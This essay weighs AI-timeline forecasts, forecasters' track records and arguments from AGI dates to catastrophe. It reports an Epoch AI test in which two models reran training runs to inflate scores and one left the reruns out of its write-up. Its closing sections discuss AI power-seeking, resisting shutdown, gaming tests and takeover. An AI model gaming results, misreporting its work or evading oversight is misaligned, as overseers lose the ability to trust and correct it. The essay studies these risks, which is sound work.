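The news would be much less dramatic if the true speed-up were at the low end of METR's range. If the pace of progress has increased by 1.3 times and AI's share is still 80%, AI has sped up progress by only about 1.2 times. According to Mowshowitz, the LessWrong forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The low end would have surprised him very little, but METR's central estimate was well above what he expected.

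The choice of model can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with eight adjustable numbers. Its result, according to METR's list of research *Notes*, was 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, just outside the near term. Kwa published it before the new evidence came out, so the model would presumably give an earlier date now.

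### Why twice the progress might take ten times the labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds, because researchers control only some of what drives progress.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total to four requires algorithms to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the total, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

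Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that output follows the square root of each. She considers a two- to threefold increase in output, which would take four to nine times the labor with the same computing power. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises the figure to roughly ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Her estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but that figure comes from an emoji poll, which is weak evidence.

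If AI keeps improving, researchers will speed up further, and Cotra writes in the subtitle of her post that a "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Cotra works at METR, but the views are her own, and she took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material.

Any error in the estimated speed-up becomes a larger error in her result. If AI has made overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, and computing and algorithms used to contribute equally, the same calculation gives about twice the labor instead of nine times, before any allowance for the easy discoveries. A doubling is close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a separate METR survey.

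The square-root assumption implies that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments, which is not true in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If that model is right, no amount of AI labor could have doubled Anthropic's progress on its own. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a hard computing bottleneck, provided that METR is right about the cause.

Cotra's point about easy discoveries also counts against the extrapolation, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace.

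### Can AI do the research alone?

METR measured people working with AI, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of that ability. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, a strong existing method for the later stages of training and asked them to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper it came from.

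GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method. Sol's method initially achieved 35%, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and both noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. If people have to check every result for such problems, AI saves them less time than its output suggests.

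Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, and neither matched it. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with an idea and carrying it out are still obstacles.

The test covers one demanding technique. People had already found that it worked well enough to publish, after an unknown number of other ideas had failed. A human team with the same budget and no hint might not have matched it either. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Their result is strong evidence that AI couldn't replace AI researchers in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't contradict METR, because a model that can't run a project could still save researchers days of programming.

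*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents managed all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but together with Epoch's test they suggest that AI still can't decide what to investigate, even though it can write the code.

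### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil predicted that within a year AI would be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

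Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development through software improvements alone. AI would have to become many orders of magnitude better at using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data before the improvements ran out. If it did, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that this will happen, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks companies will probably automate AI research in 2027, and expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates.

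Erdil has a good point that the evidence is limited. METR measured about a year of faster progress at a company that was still hiring people and adding chips. That doesn't show what would happen with fixed resources, or whether the gains would continue for ten years' worth of progress. But while Erdil's argument is a reason to doubt an explosion, it is a weaker reason to think ordinary progress would take until 2040.

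The gap between the two is also smaller than their dates suggest. According to Patel, Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If we treat that as equivalent to full automation, and spread the other 30 points needed to reach the median evenly from 2029 to 2040, Erdil's chance by the end of 2031 is a little over a quarter. AGI is a lower bar than AI that beats every expert, so the chance of AGI by then should be at least as high, and a 2040 median is compatible with taking near-term AGI seriously.

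### What would settle the disagreement

People who accept that Anthropic has sped up can still disagree about why, and agreeing on the cause doesn't settle how long the speedup will last.

| Disputed premise | Who doubts it | What would help decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled | Anyone who prefers the 1.4 estimate | Whether its next models, and its rivals', stay on the steeper line |
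| AI caused most of the change | Some of Anthropic's staff | Trials that randomly give researchers stronger or weaker AI |
| The loop can run for years without many more chips | Erdil | Whether progress keeps accelerating while computing for experiments grows no faster than before |
| AI will soon do whole research projects | *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* | New models' results on methods they have never seen |

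METR has begun trials of this sort. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned some of them to Fable 5 and the rest to the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Because the pilot compares two models, it measures how much research gains from better AI, which is the least certain number in the formula for the loop. But a script's running time is easy to check, so the same experiment on a messier problem would be more informative.

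Computing bottlenecks are harder to study from outside, since only the companies know how they divide their resources. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and computing power their teams receive. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would add almost nothing, AI labor probably wouldn't add much either.

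The 2027 forecast can be tested against the pace of progress at Anthropic, which should climb well above twice the old rate during 2027 if the loop is self-sustaining. If the pace stays near twice the old rate, AI's growing contribution is only offsetting diminishing returns. By the end of 2028, every date in the AI Futures Project's list will have passed.

AGI could still arrive soon if that forecast is wrong. Even without a feedback loop, a time horizon that kept doubling every four months would reach a work-year in 2029. Someone who doesn't expect a feedback loop has a good reason to doubt AGI in 2027, but needs a further argument to rule it out by 2031.

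## How to score forecasters on their record

Erdil and Kokotajlo have seen much the same evidence, but their predicted dates for AGI are more than a decade apart, so readers may ask whose earlier forecasts were right. Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI yet, but many forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and particular achievements, and enough of those dates have passed to compare their records.

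### The Brier score

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1.

Todd gave a 7% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and in November AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd's penalty is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. A forecaster who had said 50% would have received a penalty of 0.25. If the deadline had passed without a solution, Todd's penalty would have been 0.005, and the other forecaster's would still have been 0.25.

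Squaring the difference rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a true chance q and a forecaster says p. The average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is luck, which the forecaster can't control. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. One bad score proves little. If the chance really was 7%, an excellent forecaster would still lose 0.86 on about one such question in 14.

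### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated that progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
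| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
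| AI solves a Millennium-type problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd had expected faster progress than most people on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The researchers' date of 2054 comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and AI achieved the result 28 years before that date. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw it. He made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

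Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. If a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks negligible.

The last row matters as much as the others. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected the economy to continue much as before, and it did. Anyone who foresaw the FrontierMath scores and inferred mass unemployment by 2026 would have been badly wrong about unemployment. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out to be too high.

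### Whether a good record lasts

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, which asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The 2016 group did very well. They predicted too early a year for six milestones, too late a year for six, and exactly the right year for others, including writing a high school history essay, which they expected in 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90% range, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

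The 2022 group, mostly different people answering the same questions, did very badly. Nine milestones came sooner than they expected and none came later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

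Alexander suggests that people pick a comfortable number of years from now instead of a specific date. If a researcher says "about six years" for any moderately hard task, that answer can be right in 2016 and wrong in 2022. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical expected date moved three years later, half the six-year shift we would see if people always gave the same number of years.

Even the 2016 group's success depends on when someone grades its forecasts. The group didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066. That forecast was unresolved when Alexander wrote, but by the autumn of 2026 AI had proved such theorems, 40 years early.

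Metaculus users may once have made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to progress faster than it did. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of this. Underestimating AI therefore looks like the typical mistake of the years since 2022, and correcting for it by moving every date earlier would fail if progress slowed.

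### The 2022 tournament

Questions fixed in advance make for a fairer test. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. The table shows the chance each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

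| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but still not well. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and the experts' gets 0.84. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million,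 but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Individual participants clearly beat educated members of the public, but not two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. This somewhat supports extrapolating trends over short periods. However, many of the questions suited the algorithms because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

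The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about existential risks, and found no significant relationship. The tournament therefore doesn't support the argument, sometimes made, that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk deserve extra trust because of their record. It doesn't support the opposite claim, that the best forecasters are the alarmed ones, either.

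In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd gives little weight to the superforecasters' 2022 views on AGI because they predate ChatGPT, and because the forecasters also predicted computing power poorly and had proved their skill mainly on near-term politics. These are good reasons to discount the 2022 forecasts but weaker reasons to discount superforecasters now, since by the spring of 2026 those on the LEAP panel gave slightly earlier dates than the experts did.

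### People who expected AGI soon

Another survey tested forecasters much closer to the online communities that worry about AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its own newsletter, to make forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

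Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly good, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high on a programming test (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how much other people would come to share their concerns. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

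The closest thing to a test of their fears was a set of questions on whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time, and on weapons they expected too little danger. However, the ratings measure what a model could help someone do, and an increase in one is far less serious than an actual disaster.

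People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, if they think benchmarks miss most of what matters. Ege Erdil holds roughly that view, and we can't judge whether he is right from a year of accurate benchmark forecasts.

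### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their AGI forecasts often enough for outsiders to track every change. The table gives each forecaster's median date for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
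| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole team) | Same range |

The first four rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 row subtracts 1.5 years because Kokotajlo and colleagues said their medians had moved by that much.

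Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had been 2027 when the team began work, and they kept that year partly because he still thought it was the most likely and partly to avoid rewriting. His colleagues' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and the post describes the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one.

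The dates then moved later, as progress in 2025 was slower than the fastest pace some people had thought possible. ryan_greenblatt, for instance, had seen a reasonable case for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and the best models fell far short of that. In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Lifland and colleagues report that by August, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. In November, the whole team moved its dates earlier again because METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic.

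Changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself, though newspapers treated the move to later dates as a retreat. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Lifland's older forecasts fail this test. His median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have done better by guessing earlier each time. In 2021 he had allowed for the possibility that people in AI safety are selected for expecting AGI soon, which was sensible but seems to have made his forecasts too late.

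Since April 2025 the revisions have gone in both directions, which is healthier, but they have been large. Kokotajlo's date moved about three years in the ten months to November 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people reacted too quickly to METR's estimate. That estimate concerns the automation of AI research, and people who expect AGI late usually think the obstacles are elsewhere, such as in collecting data from other fields. This is a strong objection to the new AGI date, but a much weaker one to the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher.

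### Grading the scenario itself

*AI 2027* also contains many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with events. In February they found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, something the scenario places 24 months ahead would take 37 months. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which would shorten the 37 months to 32. In August Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them.

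Part of the improvement comes from a change in what they graded. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and they say so openly. One of these had been a clear miss. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, rose from 72% to 85%, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

Results on the other measures varied widely. OpenAI's 2025 revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and public concern about AI had grown much less than predicted.

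The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of the predicted level. This was a serious criticism, because that contribution drives the rest of the scenario. METR's later estimate put the same quantity five months ahead of the scenario in November. AI's effect on research may have grown enormously within the year, but the swing also suggests that nobody can measure it well yet.

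Here too, the score depends on whether forecasts are checked against tests or real work. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons on METR's tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, or 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had drawn incorrectly in 2025. Naam finds that the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times too long when measured against OpenAI's and Google's internal figures.

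### Deadlines that company leaders missed

Company leaders seldom attach a probability to a prediction, but they sometimes give a date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three predictions as missed. It also marks as missed the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. It lists one success, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal.

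If each of the five predictions had carried 90% confidence, the average Brier score would be 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Yet Todd found leaders only slightly too optimistic. Both can be true because a prediction that comes true three months late gets the same yes-or-no grade as one that never comes true. Todd advises allowing six to 18 months for what a leader expects in six.

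Some predictions will still score badly under that rule. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk promised full self-driving within about a year. We can't use a deadline that is always a year away to estimate when the technology will arrive.

Predictions can also come true without the consequences people expect. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. It also cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, even as revenue across the industry exceeded most outside forecasts.

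### From a track record to AGI and doom

All these records contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. Forecasters' results on all four AI questions in the tournament probably depended on whether they realized in 2022 that language models would keep improving quickly, so the superforecasters' four bad results are closer to one mistake than to four. Todd's benchmarks have the same problem because they largely reflect a single burst of progress.

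Hindsight affects which predictions people grade. Todd wrote after AI had astonished mathematicians, so the comparison includes mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its one success in five is a poor guide to how often company leaders are right. The tournament avoids this problem because its questions date from 2022, but only those with early deadlines have resolved so far.

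Predicting benchmarks is also a different skill from predicting AGI. By September 2026, AI had nearly mastered FrontierMath without a large effect on GDP. A forecaster who predicts the scores correctly can still be wrong about how much they matter, and that error will only become clear later.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score, partly because nobody will be able to score them if the catastrophe happens. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of doom by 2030 and another gives 20%. If 2030 passes safely, their squared-error penalties are 0.0001 and 0.04, and the evidence favors the first person by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about five to four.

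The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, their penalties will be 0.98 and 0.83, and both groups will have scored badly on the most important question about AI they were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't.

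## How to get from an AGI date to a probability of catastrophe

Even if a forecaster has an excellent record, getting from their AGI date to a probability of catastrophe takes a separate argument about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them. The usual argument has four steps: AI systems pursue goals of their own, those goals conflict with ours, safeguards fail, and nobody can reverse the failure.

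A system can have a goal in this sense without feelings or consciousness. A chess program pursues checkmate, and companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. The conflict would come from training. Developers reward behavior they can measure instead of choosing a system's objectives directly, so a system that earns high marks for its reports may have learned to impress the graders rather than to be accurate. Many different objectives would also give it a reason to acquire money and computing power, and to keep people from switching it off, because these help with almost any plan. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

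Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to other researchers' mathematical results supporting the idea that AI systems would seek power because it is useful. The informal argument also has a gap. Most people find money useful, but few try to take over a country to get it, so the usefulness of power doesn't show how much of it a system would seek or what risks it would take.

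Safeguards include testing a system before release, monitoring it afterward and shutting it down if it misbehaves. They could fail if a system recognizes a test and behaves well until it is in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness as a precondition for the danger. The last step separates doom from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system might actively work against the people trying to contain it.

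### Carlsmith's six premises

That comparison comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy that assigned a probability to each premise of the argument. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some important tasks | 65% | 65% |
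| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that looks attractive to use but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

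In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total from about 5% to more than 10%. Before then, he had tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The total leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a dictator using obedient AI to seize permanent control.

An AGI date most directly affects the first premise. Someone certain such systems will exist by 2031 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the 2021 total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Also being certain about the incentives raises it to 9.9%. On these numbers, a person could be certain of near-term AGI and still put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at one in ten. The rest of the disagreement is about the middle three premises.

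### When multiplying misleads

Small differences at each step lead to very different overall probabilities. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, six at 80% give about 26%, and six at 95% give about 74%. Two people who both call every step "likely" can therefore disagree about whether doom is likely.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thinks this method produces numbers that are much too low. People avoid extreme probabilities because they like to seem reasonably uncertain, so each added step lowers the final probability. Multiplying six steps at 50% each gives less than 2%, whatever the subject. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver used this approach to give Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump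 would have to survive and given him roughly even odds at each.

Silver's mistake was to estimate the odds at each later stage without considering that the candidate had survived the earlier ones. A candidate who gets through two or three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his odds should improve as he goes. Failures to control AI could be related in the same way. Suppose doom requires three failures, and we think it equally likely that controlling AI is hard or easy. If it is hard, each failure has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the failures tend to happen together, so the chance of all three is actually 36.5%. To get that figure by multiplying, a forecaster would have to use 50%, 82% and 89%, because each failure is evidence that control is hard.

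Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to include this effect, since each one assumes the steps before it. He warns that people find it hard to imagine having actually learned that the earlier premises are true. As a check, he condensed the argument into three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six original premises, he got 69%. The number of steps affected Soares's answer far less than his views about AI did.

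Soares also argues that survival needs many things to go right. Researchers have to find a way to control AI, companies have to use it properly, and governments may have to restrain anyone less careful. If survival required six such successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of doom would be 74%. If doom required six things to happen instead, the same cautious 80% for each would give a 26% chance of doom. Eli Lifland similarly thinks Carlsmith's framing biases readers toward low estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he suggests asking how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it avoids catastrophe.

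But Soares's version has the same weakness as the one he criticizes. Successes can go together too, and a very good technical solution could make up for poor cooperation between governments. Soares accepts this but stays above 90% for doom within our lifetimes because he thinks human incompetence links the steps, and he cites the response to COVID-19 as evidence. So his high number depends on a judgment about institutions that can't be derived from the arithmetic.

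Multiplying the premises' probabilities also underestimates the risk if catastrophe can happen without one of them. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI capable of scientific work could quickly outperform humans in several ways, such as greater speed or mathematical ability, any of which would be enough. If five independent routes each had a 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be 67%. Carlsmith grants that his figure is a lower bound for this reason, but he adds only a percentage point or two, since nearly every scenario in which AI takes power requires someone to build the AI and then fail to control it. That seems right for the argument as a whole, although a single premise may still come true in many ways.

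### Why a detailed story feels likely

People who judge a whole story at once tend to make the opposite mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. They told students about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85% of one group ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller". It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

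Professional forecasters made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times higher. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

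The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different random group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

A scenario contains many details. If it makes ten independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Readers of a well-written scenario may feel much surer than that, because every event seems to follow naturally from the one before.

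Scenario writers usually claim less than this. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as an attempt at a concrete and plausible path, offered prizes for good alternatives, and wrote two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which people keep control. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios with two endings each, which vary in whether AI research speeds up or levels off and whether one developer dominates. Writing out the details forces an author to say who does what and when, so readers can look for the point where the story breaks down, which they can't do with a vague warning that AI could be dangerous. Scenarios are a good way to find out whether catastrophe is possible and what might lead to it, but a story being coherent is poor evidence of how likely it is.

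### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

The best-known case for near-certain doom is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. They argue that developers can't choose an AI's drives, because training produces a collection of drives that happened to earn good scores. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. Once an AI is far more intelligent than people, they say, it will find ways to satisfy its drives that have nothing to do with us, and humans will be an obstacle and a source of materials. Nobody can predict a good chess program's moves, but it still beats us because it plays better. They expect an AI like this to defeat us for the same reason, and we would get no second attempt. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

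The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks because developers can test an AI in many situations and retrain it when it goes wrong, whereas nothing in natural selection checked whether early humans cared about descendants. Current models also mostly do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behavior in a system too weak to take over is little evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. This is a fair point, but it makes our experience with current models weaker evidence both for and against catastrophe, so it supports uncertainty more than confidence in doom.

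Near-certainty of catastrophe also requires each step of the argument to be very likely. If there are four steps and each has a 95% chance of holding, the overall probability is 81%. For the total to exceed 95%, the steps must average almost 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the steps share a cause and that there are many routes to failure, and both points can legitimately raise the total. But a forecaster would also have to be almost sure that nobody finds a workable method of control, that no early accident leads to a ban, and that the theory about how AI develops drives is correct. The evidence on those questions is too limited to justify that confidence.

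### How the estimates compare

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, their medians were 2.1% and 12%, respectively. Experts on the LEAP panel considered a catastrophe of the same size in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event using a question adapted from AI Impacts.

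| Group | Outcome | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030, 10% if rapid |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | About 50% |

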